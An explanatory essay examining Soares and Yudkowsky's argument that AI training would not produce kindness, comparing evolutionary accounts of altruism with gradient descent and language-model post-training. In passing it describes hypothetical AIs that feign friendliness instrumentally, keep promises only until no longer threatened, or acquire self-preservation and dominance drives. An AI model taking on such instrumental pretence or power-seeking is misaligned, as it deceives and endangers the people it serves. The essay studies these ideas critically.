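# The argument that niceness is unnatural for minds not shaped by human evolution

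## How evolution could make humans kind, and how AI models are trained

Kindness means giving some weight, for its own sake, to what other beings want, including beings too weak to repay a favour or punish a wrong. Several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that humans are kind because of particular evolutionary pressures and accidents in the design of their brains. They conclude that an AI model would not turn out kind by default, because developers produce models by a different process that lacks those pressures and accidents. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this case in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), which uses "niceness" for the same cluster of traits. He and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky restate it in *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone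 Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The argument compares natural selection, which acted on human ancestors through the children they left, with gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's internal numbers until the network does well on a measured task. Whether gradient descent could also produce kindness depends a good deal on how natural selection produced it, and biologists have some quite exact results on that question.

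### The cost of helping

Suppose a forager gives some meat to a hungry neighbour. The gift lowers the giver's fitness by 1 unit and raises the neighbour's by 3, because the neighbour needs the meat more. Fitness is roughly the number of surviving offspring an individual can expect. One meal changes it by far less than one child, but only the ratio matters here. Biologists call the act altruistic if it leaves the giver with lower fitness overall, whatever the giver intended.

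Now suppose a fraction *p* of the population carries a gene for giving, and people meet at random. Everyone receives 3 with probability *p*, and givers also lose 1, so a giver averages 3*p* − 1 and a non-giver averages 3*p*. Non-givers therefore leave more descendants at every value of *p*, and the gene for giving dies out. The population gets worse off as this happens, because people average 2 each when everyone gives and 0 when no one does. For giving to survive, its benefits have to go more often to givers than to non-givers, and the evolutionary accounts of kindness mostly explain how that happens.

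### Kin selection

One way evolution could favour kindness is through help to relatives. Hamilton (1963), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, argued that a gene causing altruism can spread whether or not the behaviour benefits the animal performing it. The gene spreads if it is more common among the genes that the behaviour adds to the next generation than in the population as a whole. Relatives are more likely than average to carry the gene, so helping them can meet this condition.

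The result now goes by the name of Hamilton's rule:

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *r* is their relatedness, the probability that the two share a given gene by descent. Full siblings have *r* = 1/2, so for a gift of meat to a brother, *rb* is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. This exceeds the cost of 1, so selection favours the gift. For a half-brother (*r* = 1/4) *rb* falls to 0.75, and for a first cousin (*r* = 1/8) to 0.375, so selection works against both gifts. Hamilton expressed the condition as a ratio of the recipient's gain to the helper's loss, which must be more than two for a full sibling and more than four for a half-sibling. By the same reasoning, it must be more than eight for a first cousin.

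Because *r* measures genetic similarity above the population's average, two humans can share more than 99 per cent of their DNA and still not count as relatives. Help that reaches carriers and non-carriers of G in proportion to their numbers changes those proportions only through the helper's own loss. Hamilton concluded that helping whoever happens to be near, as birds do with warning cries, should evolve only where the risk is very slight and the average neighbour is not too distant a relative. In a camp of foragers with an average relatedness of 1/8, an indiscriminate gift that gives the recipient a benefit of 3 would have to cause the giver a loss of less than 0.375.

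A year later Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, gave the name "inclusive fitness" to the quantity that this kind of selection tends to increase. It is an individual's own reproduction plus the individual's effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. Hamilton claimed only that organisms should evolve to behave as if they were trying to maximise inclusive fitness, not that they would have this aim.

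### Reciprocity, reputation and the choice of partners

Kin selection cannot explain gifts between friends. Suppose that two unrelated foragers can each feed the other, and that after every exchange they will meet again with probability *w*. Each plays tit-for-tat, the strategy that won two computer tournaments held by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. A forager playing it gives the first time and then does whatever the other did last time.

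The number of exchanges averages 1/(1 − *w*). Two tit-for-tat players each gain 3 and lose 1 in every exchange, so each one's total averages 2/(1 − *w*). A cheat who never gives collects 3 from a tit-for-tat player once and nothing afterwards. Reciprocating therefore beats cheating when 2/(1 − *w*) > 3, that is, when *w* > 1/3. For example, if two players have an even chance of meeting again after each exchange (*w* = 1/2), a reciprocator expects 4 and a cheat expects 3. In general, reciprocating does better when *w* > *c*/*b*.

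That threshold is enough only when reciprocators are already common. A lone reciprocator among cheats gives once, loses 1 and gets nothing back. If half the population reciprocates, *w* has to exceed 1/2 before reciprocators do better than cheats, and if only a third does, 3/5. So reciprocity is easier to keep going than to start. Mistakes can also disrupt it. When one of two tit-for-tat players accidentally fails to give, the other retaliates, and the two can go on retaliating against each other for a long time. A more generous version of the strategy still gives after a refusal with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, two times in three in this example. It does better when players make mistakes, so selection can favour some forgiveness.

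People also feed strangers they will never meet again. Evolution can favor this through reputation, a mechanism biologists call indirect reciprocity. Let *q* be the probability that a giver knows the record of the person asking, and suppose givers refuse only those they know to be cheats. A giver among givers nets 2 per encounter. A cheat receives 3 whenever the giver does not know the cheat's record, which averages 3(1 − *q*). Giving does better than cheating when 2 > 3(1 − *q*), or *q* > 1/3, which is the same threshold, *c*/*b*, as before. For this to work, people have to watch one another, remember what they saw and tell others. Simple forms of indirect reciprocity occur in other animals, but only humans seem to have the full form, presumably because gossip needs language.

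Foragers can also choose whom to hunt with, so generous people may benefit by attracting better partners. In *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe a problem that reciprocity alone doesn't solve. Banks lend most readily to customers who need money least. By the same logic, someone badly hurt is unlikely to be able to return a favour just when they need help most. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that selection favoured people who made themselves hard to replace in someone else's life, and who could tell which of their companions valued them in that way. Soares similarly presumes that kind ancestors had more children because they formed alliances and won trust more easily.

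Punishing cheats increases cooperation in most models. But punishing also reduces the punisher's own fitness, so it needs explaining too, and existing models explain it by reputation, group selection or who lives next to whom. The review *Human cooperation* (2013) defines a mechanism as a structure of interaction that can cause selection to favour cooperation over defection. This definition excludes behaviours that themselves need an evolutionary explanation.

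### Selected function and felt motive

The forager feeds his brother out of love, or pity, or discomfort at eating in front of someone who has nothing, without doing any of this arithmetic in his head. Natural selection preserved the wiring that produces these feelings because it led to the right acts often enough. A trait's selected function, meaning the effect that caused it to spread, can therefore be completely different from the felt motive of the individual who has it.

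In the simple case of food, people evolved a desire for what tastes good. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, nobody eats as part of a plan to have more children. They add a reason why selection produced a desire instead. Ancestors about as clever as squirrels could not understand metabolism, so making them eat for their health would have required genes for a concept of health, for knowing which foods are healthy, and for connecting that knowledge to behaviour. A liking for certain tastes was easier to evolve, and in the ancestral environment it had nearly the same effect.

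Pinker's *Emotions about People, Part 1*, a handout for an introductory psychology course at MIT, matches the social emotions to moves in the repeated game. Liking goes with the opening gift to a promising partner, anger with the response to a cheat, and gratitude with the returned favour. Sympathy directs help to those most in need, where the benefit is large and the cost to the helper small (a high *b*/*c*), and guilt makes a cheat overcompensate afterwards. The handout also describes experiments in which subjects checked a rule about employee benefits. Those who imagined working in the benefits office looked for one sort of violation, and those who imagined working for the employees' union looked for the opposite sort. Pinker attributes this to a cheater detector.

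A motive of this kind has to be triggered by something the individual can perceive, and nobody perceives *r*, *w* or *q*. People can perceive who grew up in the same household, who lives nearby, whose face is familiar and who is crying. In a small band, those cues matched kinship and the chance of future help in return fairly well. The cues still trigger the motive when neither is present. Adoptive parents love children who share none of their recent ancestry. A traveller gives money to a beggar in a city he will never visit again, and a child brings home an injured bird. None of this helping satisfies Hamilton's rule, and helping the beggar or the bird doesn't meet either reciprocity threshold. The pity is still real, and it doesn't come from a hidden calculation of advantage. Selection for helping that benefited the helper's genes could therefore leave people with concern for beings who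 can never help them in return.

It also follows that humans do not pursue reproduction as such. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* notes that they regularly trade it off against other things, a claim it calls hopefully uncontroversial. Contraception is the usual example. Sperm donation is perhaps a better one, since a man could father many more children that way than most men ever have, with little effort or expense, yet very few men donate.

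The account does not settle how far kindness should spread beyond its original objects. Selection presumably also left people suspicious of outsiders, and cues can trigger that suspicion too. Many people now believe that animals have moral claims that do not depend on any human interest, and some philosophers argue that none of the standard evolutionary mechanisms predicts this belief. Few people act on it consistently, which also needs explaining. Mismatched cues can explain the child and the bird, but a considered principle that all suffering counts looks like the product of argument and culture acting on an evolved motive. Nobody has a good estimate of how much each contributed.

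### What biologists agree on and what they dispute

Biologists agree on a fair amount about how altruism evolves. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (Kramer and Meunier, 2016) describes kin selection as the dominant evolutionary framework for social behaviour, and reports that its best-known prediction, that social behaviour should correlate with relatedness, has found support across very different groups of organisms. Both sides of the long dispute over group selection also accept that altruism needs positive assortment, which means that altruists must meet other altruists more often than they would by chance.

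Group selection is the idea that a trait can spread because groups containing it do better than other groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, Darwin raised it in 1871 to explain self-sacrifice among humans. The entry gives the example of vervet monkeys. Within a group, monkeys that give alarm calls do worse than those that keep quiet, but a group with many callers is more likely to survive. Hamilton distrusted the idea. He wrote that selection between groups is slow, while selection within them goes on all the time. He also objected that J. B. S. Haldane's model, in which altruism spread through small tribes, left out the fact that altruists must eventually dwindle to nothing within each tribe. The only exception he saw was if tribes were periodically reshuffled in a way that happened to bring altruists back together.

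Later theorists built models with this kind of reshuffling, and a version of the meat example shows why the two camps are often describing the same process. Suppose people are sorted into pairs, and each giver loses 1 to provide a partner with 3. Two givers net 2 each, and two non-givers get 0. In a mixed pair, the giver loses 1 and the non-giver gains 3. Givers therefore do worse than their partners in mixed pairs, but pairs of givers do best of all. Here *r* is a giver's probability of having a giver as partner minus a non-giver's probability of having one. On average, givers receive 3*r* more than non-givers do and lose 1 by giving. Giving spreads if 3*r* > 1, which is Hamilton's rule again, derived by comparing groups.

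Most biologists accept this equivalence, Kramer and Meunier report, though the number of dissenters was growing when they wrote. It rests on George Price's equation, which can divide the same evolutionary change either into direct and indirect effects on fitness or into effects within and between groups. The proof covers only cases where a group's success is the average success of its members, not groups that reproduce by splitting in two. In one simple model of splitting groups, selection favours helping when *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*, where *n* is the maximum size of a group and *m* is the number of groups. With *b*/*c* at 3, helping would spread among twenty groups of up to thirty people (the right-hand side is 2.5) but not among twenty groups of up to fifty (3.5). The open questions are whether such processes produce adaptations that belong to the group as a whole, and how much they mattered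 in any actual species.

Hamilton's rule has critics, and field tests of it are scarcer than its fame suggests. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, used a long-running study of small birds in which some adults help to feed chicks that are not their own. Helping lowered the helpers' survival, so it was altruistic, and the researchers judged that the gain to relatives outweighed the loss. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* questions a common method of testing. Researchers usually estimate *b* and *c* by linear regression, fitting a straight line to data on behaviour and offspring. Cost and benefit can also be defined by comparison with what would have happened had the animal not helped, and on that definition whether the rule holds depends on how fitness responds to helping and how the population is structured. The article argues that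 the usual estimates do not test the rule on either definition. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, tries to reconcile the two sides. He grants that the regression version cannot make useful predictions but keeps it as a way of organising research. He also thinks inclusive fitness approximately describes what happens when selection is weak, which is where Hamilton expected complex adaptations to build up.

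The question is even less settled for humans. Customs differ between groups, and they can spread by imitation or conquest much faster than genes. Kramer and Meunier note that accounts of cultural group selection often attribute it to war. If war did drive it, it would have rewarded kindness within the group but could have made people less kind to enemies. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy emphasises shared child-rearing instead. Human mothers depended on grandmothers, siblings and other helpers to feed slow-growing children. Hrdy argues that infants who were good at reading and engaging those helpers survived more often, which would have favoured an early interest in what other people feel. Long-tailed tits also share the feeding of chicks but show no sign of general benevolence, so shared rearing would need to be combined with something else to produce it, probably a large brain.

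Mathematical models show several sets of conditions under which help that disadvantages the helper can spread, but they don't identify which set made humans kind. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that biologists have missed at least one vital cause, so nobody could reproduce human kindness by copying the known ones. This is a fair objection to trying to breed kindness in a simulated tribe. The same uncertainty also makes it harder to be confident that AI training lacks an essential ingredient, because nobody has a list of the essential ingredients.

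### How developers train a language model

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them, arranged in 126 layers. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

At the start the parameters are random and the predictions worthless. Gradient descent improves them. Suppose the text reads "she gave the hungry child some", the next word is in fact "bread", and the model assigned "bread" a probability of 0.2. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 1.61. Calculus then yields, for each of the billions of parameters, how much the error would rise or fall if that parameter were slightly larger. This set of numbers is the gradient, and the procedure moves every parameter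 a small step against it:

new value = old value − step size × gradient

If the probability of "bread" rises to 0.25, the error falls to 1.39. Repeating this over trillions of tokens is pretraining, the first and longest stage for most models. The text is mostly human writing of every sort, and it contains both cruelty and generosity. To predict what generous and malicious characters do next, a network has to learn something about generosity and malice. After pretraining alone, a model will continue a text in either voice.

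Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers usually start with example conversations in which people or other models give the kind of answer the developers want, and they train the network to predict those answers. Like pretraining, this is imitation learning, because the network learns to produce what someone else would have written in the same context.

In the next stage, people look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *s*. A common formula sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(*s*A − *s*B)), so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of 2 points means about 88 per cent. Some developers have another AI model do part of the rating, guided by written principles. The assistant then produces new answers,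 the reward model scores them, and gradient descent adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned a reward. It still uses gradient descent, but with a different objective. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with, which preserves much of what it learned in pretraining.

In the most recent kind of reinforcement learning, the reward depends on whether the model succeeds at a task. The model works on a mathematics problem or a piece of software, and a program checks whether the answer is right or the tests pass. Developers have relied on this outcome-based training since the first "reasoning models", which write out long chains of intermediate steps, appeared in late 2024. Nobody has to demonstrate the solution, and the steps need not resemble anything a person would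 do. Consideration for others doesn't increase the reward in such tasks unless the designers build it into the check.

### What training lacks and what it has instead

Training an AI model involves no kin or offspring. Gradient descent adjusts one set of parameters; it does not keep a population of parents whose children inherit a gene for helping. Two running copies of a model are more alike than identical twins, but if one helps the other during training, helping becomes more common only if the developers reward it. Relatedness, *r*, therefore has no role. Finished models do undergo selection in a looser sense, since companies keep building on the ones that succeed. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosopher of science Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, examines an argument of this type from the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects natural selection among AI systems to instil drives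 for self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources. That pressure would act on top of training, and kindness would have to withstand it.

A network also begins training without a body or nervous system like a human's. A person who sees someone drop a rock on their toe has toes too, and the same kind of nervous system. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this similarity played a part in the origin of empathy.

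A language model is instead shaped by human text, human ratings and task rewards. Ratings resemble reputation only a little. A generous forager gives up meat and makes up the loss later through other people's help. A considerate answer also earns approval, but the model gives up nothing to write it, and the rating changes its parameters directly. The evolutionary puzzle was how helping could survive despite the helper's sacrifice. That puzzle hardly arises in post-training, because developers who want helpful behaviour can reward it.

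The function of a behavior doesn't determine the motive behind it. A model might get a high rating for a considerate answer because it gives weight to what the user wants, because it has learned what raters approve of, or because it has a large collection of habits that amount to no motive at all. Similarly, either pity or cold calculation could have led people to share meat, and natural selection produced a good deal of pity in humans.

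Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that gradient descent would produce kindness as evolution did, and one of their reasons is capacity. The genetic instructions for building a human had to fit into 3 billion DNA bases, about 750 megabytes, and natural selection could add only a handful of bits each generation. This favored short recipes. Gradient descent sets every parameter directly and can store enormous numbers of separate patterns, so a short recipe has less of an advantage, although they grant that some bias towards simplicity remains. The figures are sound enough, but they don't show how strong that bias is or whether a simple solution to the training task would be a kind one.

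Evolution may also be the wrong thing to compare with training. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* objects to the analogy in an argument about AI capabilities, and looks instead at the difference between evolution and the learning that an animal does within its lifetime. The objection also applies to kindness, because evolution shaped a brain that acquires values while growing up among people, rather than writing those values into adult brains. If training corresponds to growing up, then the human writing a model learns from matters more, and its counterpart to our ancestral environment matters less. But this comparison is imperfect too, because a newborn already has hunger, pain and an interest in faces, while a network starts pretraining with a fixed architecture and random parameters. Anything in the network that functions like those drives has to come from the text,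 the ratings or the tasks used in training.

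## Yudkowsky and Soares: kindness depended on accidents of human history

In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues against the hopeful view that an AI could come to value kindness through training. Training shapes a mind gradually, and may reward it for getting along with other agents that have their own wishes and penalize it for crossing them. On the hopeful view, a young mind has a limited number of ways to do well in those conditions, and one of the more common ones is to adopt kindness, compassion and respect for others' wishes as goals in themselves, much as people do. Supporters don't claim that this outcome is guaranteed, but if it is common enough, developers who aim for it could probably achieve it. The resulting AI might be glad to share the future with people even if it had no taste for human art or jokes.

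Soares calls this an amalgam of suggestions he tentatively attributes to several people, including Divia Eden, John Wentworth and advocates of shard theory. Shard theory is the idea that a learning mind develops many drives from whatever earned it rewards, with each drive tied to certain situations.

He also concedes that there is some evidence for the view. If pretending to care worked as well as caring, sociopaths should have outbred everyone else by now, and they haven't. People are good at spotting cheats, and they can also spot someone who wants a deal but doesn't care about them. Those who are spotted do less well. More generally, no simple change to human psychology would make people much more successful at reproducing. So in human society as it stands, people do better if they care about others in a way those others can check.

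This evidence is good, but it only concerns humans living among humans. Real caring has an advantage over pretence only to the extent that others see through the pretence. Sociopathy could also have stayed rare because cheats do well when there are few of them and badly when there are many, in which case selection would keep a small number around indefinitely. An AI might be a much better or much worse actor than a human sociopath, and its developers can inspect it in ways that people can't inspect each other.

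### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky had worked out part of the opposing case by 2009. Soares set it out as four propositions in October 2022, and the two of them added an argument about culture in the 2025 supplement. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Kindness spread among human ancestors because of what it did for them, such as helping them form alliances. Other traits could have done the same work.
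2. A mind that does come to share the aims of others can do so in many different ways. The human way depends on the details of ancestral life and of the human brain.
3. Human empathy relied on people having brains like those of the people around them. An AI does not start out with a brain like a human's.
4. Whatever kindness a mind acquires may not survive once the mind examines and revises its own goals.
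5. Humans came to extend kindness to everyone only after particular developments in culture and religion.
6. AI training reproduces few of these conditions, if any.

The conclusion is that an AI would not, by default, be kind in any sense that would lead it to treat people well.

Most of these steps don't depend on one another, so someone could reject the claim about religion, for instance, and keep the rest. But the argument needs the claim that AI training lacks the relevant conditions, because the other steps only describe how humans turned out.

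### Other ways to do the work of kindness

Soares gives three examples of traits that could have won allies without any concern for them: having a reputation for honesty backed by a history of it, having intentions that a partner can easily read, and merging completely with a potential ally as soon as you meet.

A forager could use only the first of these. His companions could not see his thoughts, so they had to judge him by his past behavior and by signs of feeling that are hard to fake. Two computer programs might be able to inspect each other's workings and confirm that neither plans to cheat. They might even replace themselves with a single program that pursues a compromise between their goals, so that neither could betray the other. Agents that can do these things have less need of kindness as a guarantee that they will cooperate.

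In his 2009 essay *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky imagines an agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible but isn't yet strong enough to ignore humans. It therefore models how people react and does whatever will make them well disposed towards it. It might learn to smile when it makes a paperclip, because smiling is useful. Yudkowsky compares the way this agent sees people to the way we would see a machine with levers, some of which release coins while others might fire a bullet. We would learn to operate the machine very carefully, but we wouldn't wonder how it felt.

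Yudkowsky allows that minds without sympathy could be decent trading partners. They might keep treaties because they had calculated the reprisals for breaking them. They might even cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. But they would treat others only as means to an end. This matters most when one side becomes much stronger than the other, because an agent that keeps its word only out of fear has no reason to keep it once the fear is gone, and it has no kindness towards beings too weak to repay or punish it.

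Still, the existence of other routes doesn't make them more likely than kindness. Natural selection turned a useful habit of helping into pity that people feel for its own sake. A similar process could turn an AI's useful habit of honesty into a real aversion to breaking promises, and any promises people had obtained from it would then protect them. Soares worries that an AI might find a better way to get the reward before kindness has become one of its own goals. Training would then no longer favor kindness. How often that would happen depends on how training works, so it can't be inferred from the human case.

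### The adjustable details

Soares points out that even if a mind solves the problem of trust by adopting some of its partners' aims, many details remain open. These include how much of those aims it adopts, how long its patience lasts, how it defends itself against people who exploit it or fake their friendship, which kinds of cheating it is sensitive to, and what separates grudging tolerance from real friendship. Humans have settled all of these in a very detailed way. He expects that a very different mind would settle them differently, and that people wouldn't recognise the result as niceness.

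He also offers a general reason to expect this variety. Selection favoured kindness only indirectly, because it went along with having more children in a certain environment, and it would be odd if there were only one way to turn such a by-product into a goal.

One of Soares's examples concerns power, which corrupts people in fairly familiar ways. Societies have had a long time to learn the signs and build defences. An alien mind might behave well for years, then be corrupted by a slightly different kind of power in a way nobody thought to guard against. Soares also refers to two of Yudkowsky's stories, *Kindness to Kin* and *Three Worlds Collide*. The second opens with a part called *The Baby-Eating Aliens* and imagines an intelligent, cooperative species that regards eating most of its own young as a moral duty.

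The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a less gruesome example, directly connected to Hamilton's rule, of hypothetical aliens who were good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. Evolution might have given them exact instincts about kinship, so that they sense that one individual shares 50 per cent of their ancestry and another 12.5 per cent. They might form alliances only with relatives, or with others through an explicit understanding. They could be devoted to their families and feel nothing for strangers.

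Humans have only rough cues to kinship, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that friendship, romantic love and family love blurred together into a general goodwill. They think this happened because the feelings evolved as rough shortcuts, before human ancestors were smart enough to reason explicitly about whom it was useful to help. If they are right, people are kind to strangers partly because the original mechanism was imprecise, and a more exact one would not have led them to help a beggar or an injured bird.

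However, the number of details is only limited evidence that kindness is fragile. An octopus's eye evolved separately from the human eye and differs from it in how it focuses and how its retina is laid out, yet the octopus sees well. Whether varying the details of kindness usually destroys it or leaves some version of it in place depends on what share of the possible settings are kind. Soares believes the share is small. His examples show that unkind settings exist, which nobody disputes, but not how common they are. Christiano's objections, discussed in a later section, challenge the argument on this point.

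### The empathy shortcut

The most specific part of the argument is a hypothesis about how people understand one another. In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky argues that someone who studied a brain from the outside, as a physicist studies gravity, could not hope to develop a good theory of it in a lifetime. But people have very similar brains, so they can make their own brain behave as another person's would and observe what it does.

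Yudkowsky calls this way of predicting others "empathy". He reserves "sympathy" for being pleased when another person is pleased and hurt when they are hurt. A con artist may be excellent at empathy and lack sympathy. Understanding pain lets an agent predict it accurately, but the agent can use those predictions for any purpose. The distinction therefore also answers a popular argument for optimism, that a smart enough AI would truly understand the pain of others and so would care about it. Yudkowsky and Soares list this argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page of the supplement.

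Yudkowsky suggests that natural selection added sympathy to empathy, starting with sympathy for relatives. A mother could have evolved separate urges to feed her child, keep it warm, and so on, but wincing when the child winces covers all of these needs at once. In the ancestral environment, what a child wanted usually had something to do with its survival. Selection could in principle have produced a more abstract desire for relatives to get what they want, but then the genes would have needed to specify what "wanting" is. Sympathy required only a small change to the machinery for mirroring others, which already existed.

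The same mechanism then became useful with allies. Vampire bats share blood with other bats that have shared with them, and humans could have evolved a similarly narrow urge to bring friends food. But a person who is happy when his friends are happy will find many more ways to please them, and one who winces when they are angry will avoid angering them. Yudkowsky thinks, though he says he isn't sure, that humans feel sympathy by default and have to switch it off for enemies.

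The 2009 essay relies on mirror neurons, cells that are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Neuroscientists have disputed how much these cells have to do with empathy. Later versions of the argument don't depend on them. Soares supposes only that people model others with the same architecture they use to model themselves. The two kinds of model are then in compatible formats, so thinking about someone else's pain can easily cause pain of one's own.

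The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds a guess about the order of events. Early hominids needed to tell friends from those about to betray them, so they evolved a special mode for pretending to be someone else. This mode wasn't fully separate from their own feelings, so they felt some of the pain they imagined. Evolution later reused the machinery for imagining others to let hominids form an idea of themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares say the real story is probably more complicated and may go back long before primates.

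Gradient descent can't use this shortcut in the same way, because an untrained network doesn't resemble a human brain. The network can't predict what people will find funny by checking what it finds funny itself. It has to learn about humans as it would learn about anything else, and Soares doubts that its model of them would overlap with its model of itself. Many separate parts of an AI might perform the functions that pain performs in people, with nothing that corresponds to pain as a whole. Imagining a human in pain would then not trigger anything similar in the AI.

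*Sympathetic Minds* gives another reason, which has held up less well. Yudkowsky reasoned that a program can shift its computing resources between tasks at will. It could therefore model a human separately, perhaps with different algorithms, and would have no reason to risk mixing that model's data with its own state. This reasoning fits an AI whose designers wrote its parts and kept them distinct. In a modern language model, one network does everything, and nobody decides in advance which parameters will represent the user and which the assistant.

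The training of language models somewhat resembles the sequence that Yudkowsky and Soares propose for hominids. A model learns to predict text by a vast number of human writers before developers train it to speak as one particular character, the assistant. It may well build that character from what it has already learned about people, as hominids supposedly built their idea of themselves from their models of others. This wouldn't give the network feelings that could leak, but it weakens the assumption that an AI's models of itself and of humans must be separate. Researchers can look inside a network to check whether they are.

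Soares says that his hypothesis about the origin of empathy is not decisive. He uses it as one example of how a mind with a different architecture may respond very differently to the same incentives. If empathy turned out to have some other origin, he would expect that origin to depend on peculiarities of the human brain too. This makes his position hard to refute with any single finding about empathy, but it also means that the example gives little help to a reader who is unsure whether other architectures could lead to kindness.

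### Values under reflection

*Niceness is unnatural* also argues that an AI which examines itself may not keep the kindness it has. Suppose it is nice only to smiling people in front of its camera, and not to distant people it cannot see. On noticing the inconsistency, it could extend its niceness to everyone or discard it. Soares thinks that small differences in how a mind settles such questions would lead to very different behaviour.

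### Robot arms and missionaries

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares kindness to the blood in a human arm. Someone who understood human arms but had never seen a robot might expect a robot arm to need soft skin to bend and vessels of oxygen-rich fluid to power it. Human arms have skin and blood for good reasons, but those reasons mostly concern what evolution could easily build, and they don't apply to a metal arm that runs on electricity. The metal arm works by a different design, rather than like a human arm drained of blood. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to do its tasks by a different design as well, with no need for kindness.

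The comparison with a robot arm is a useful correction to anyone who assumes that every capable mind must share human feelings. But a robot arm does bend and lift like a human arm, because its makers wanted it to. Giving weight to what others want could be like blood, a peculiarity of the human design, or it could be more like bending. We can't tell which from the comparison alone, because it depends on what developers reward and what training produces. Developers also begin a language model by fitting it to human writing, whereas engineers don't make a robot arm by fitting it to millions of recordings of human arms.

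In the supplement's other new argument, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that biology alone did not lead people to believe that everyone matters. They say it would be ahistorical to deny that Christian universalism played a role in the abolition of slavery. This is the belief that God made all human beings and that all have equal standing in heaven. They suggest that it spread because Christians who cared about the souls of distant people felt obliged to convert them, by persuasion or by force.

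Yudkowsky and Soares would like to believe that humanity would have arrived at universalism however its history had gone, but they doubt it. Chimpanzees are not universalists, and neither were many early human societies. They also think the modern world is too young to show whether universalism can outlast sincere belief in a religion that teaches it.

The case of slavery partly supports them. Quakers and evangelical Christians led much of the campaign against it in Britain and America. But other Christians owned slaves and defended the practice from the Bible, so believing in equal souls was not enough to make people oppose slavery. That belief may not have been necessary for universal concern in general, either. Centuries before Christianity, Buddhists in India extended compassion to all sentient beings, and the Stoics in Greece thought of all people as citizens of one community. In China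 in the fifth century BC, Mozi taught that people should care impartially for everyone. None of these movements ended slavery, but they suggest that humans fairly often arrive at universal concern when they argue about morals.

This weakens the claim that human kindness depended on a single religious tradition. It gives less support to the hope that an AI would be kind, because Mozi, the Buddha and the Stoics all had human brains. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about raising an AI like a child. Culture affected people as it did because of how it interacted with their particular brains. Another species would have reacted differently to each event, and the differences would have compounded as its history diverged from ours.

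### How many aliens would be kind

Yudkowsky has commented several times on how often other evolved species would care about outsiders. In *Sympathetic Minds*, he thought it "not impossible" that a significant fraction of intelligent aliens have sympathy, since what happened once could happen again. In a 2023 debate with the programmer George Hotz, he said he might give aliens he knew nothing else about roughly a 5 per cent chance of being nice.

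In the 2025 supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would be saddened, but not shocked, to find that only 1 per cent of the aliens they met were the sort to care about beings like us. The figure is not quite an estimate. They still think such concern is much more likely to be found in an alien society than to appear spontaneously in an AI trained to solve artificial problems and predict human text.

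The AI researcher Paul Christiano has summarised Yudkowsky's position as perhaps 5 per cent for aliens and about 0 per cent for AI systems. The figure for aliens matches what Yudkowsky said in the debate. The figure for AI is second-hand, though it fits the comparison in the supplement, which gives no number for AI.

None of these numbers comes from a calculation, and it is hard to see how one could when we have only one technological species to observe. But at 5 per cent, kindness would be uncommon among evolved minds, not extremely rare. Concluding that the chance is nearly zero for AI requires a separate argument that training is much less favourable to kindness than evolution is, which the accidents of human history can't show.

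### From "not human niceness" to "no weight at all"

Suppose an AI came to adopt a hundredth of its partners' aims, lost patience after one broken promise and never forgave anyone. It would not be nice in the way humans are, but it would still give some weight to what others want as an end in itself, so it would be slightly kind by the definition used here. The argument from accidents gives good reasons to think that an AI would not share the human version of kindness, but much weaker reasons to think that it would not care about people at all.

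The difference could matter enormously, because a very powerful AI could be generous while giving up very little. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If an AI could use all of that light for its own projects, and valued them in proportion to the light they used, leaving Earth its share would reduce their value by about one part in two billion. If it valued people's survival more than that, it would spare them, provided that they caused it no other trouble and that its concern was of the right kind.

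In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the last condition. They accept that an AI might conceivably learn from its training text to want free people to get what they want, as one preference among billions. They mostly guess that it wouldn't, because being ready to care a little about nearly anything one comes across seems to them a human quirk, possibly related to peer pressure. Even if it did, they expect a bad result.

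One reason is that preferences interfere with each other. Many people want to preserve nature, but given the power they would probably change it, for example by getting rid of mosquitoes that kill children or stopping parasites from eating animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to change them first. The other reason is that "free people getting what they want" can mean many things. An AI might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or nudge their development towards something it preferred. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts.

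Yudkowsky and Soares add a more extreme thought experiment, which they don't consider plausible. A superintelligence has every human value except the liking for novelty, and it gives humanity the same excellent day over and over. They therefore think it is a mistake to regard an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time as 95 per cent nice and to expect a correspondingly good future from it.

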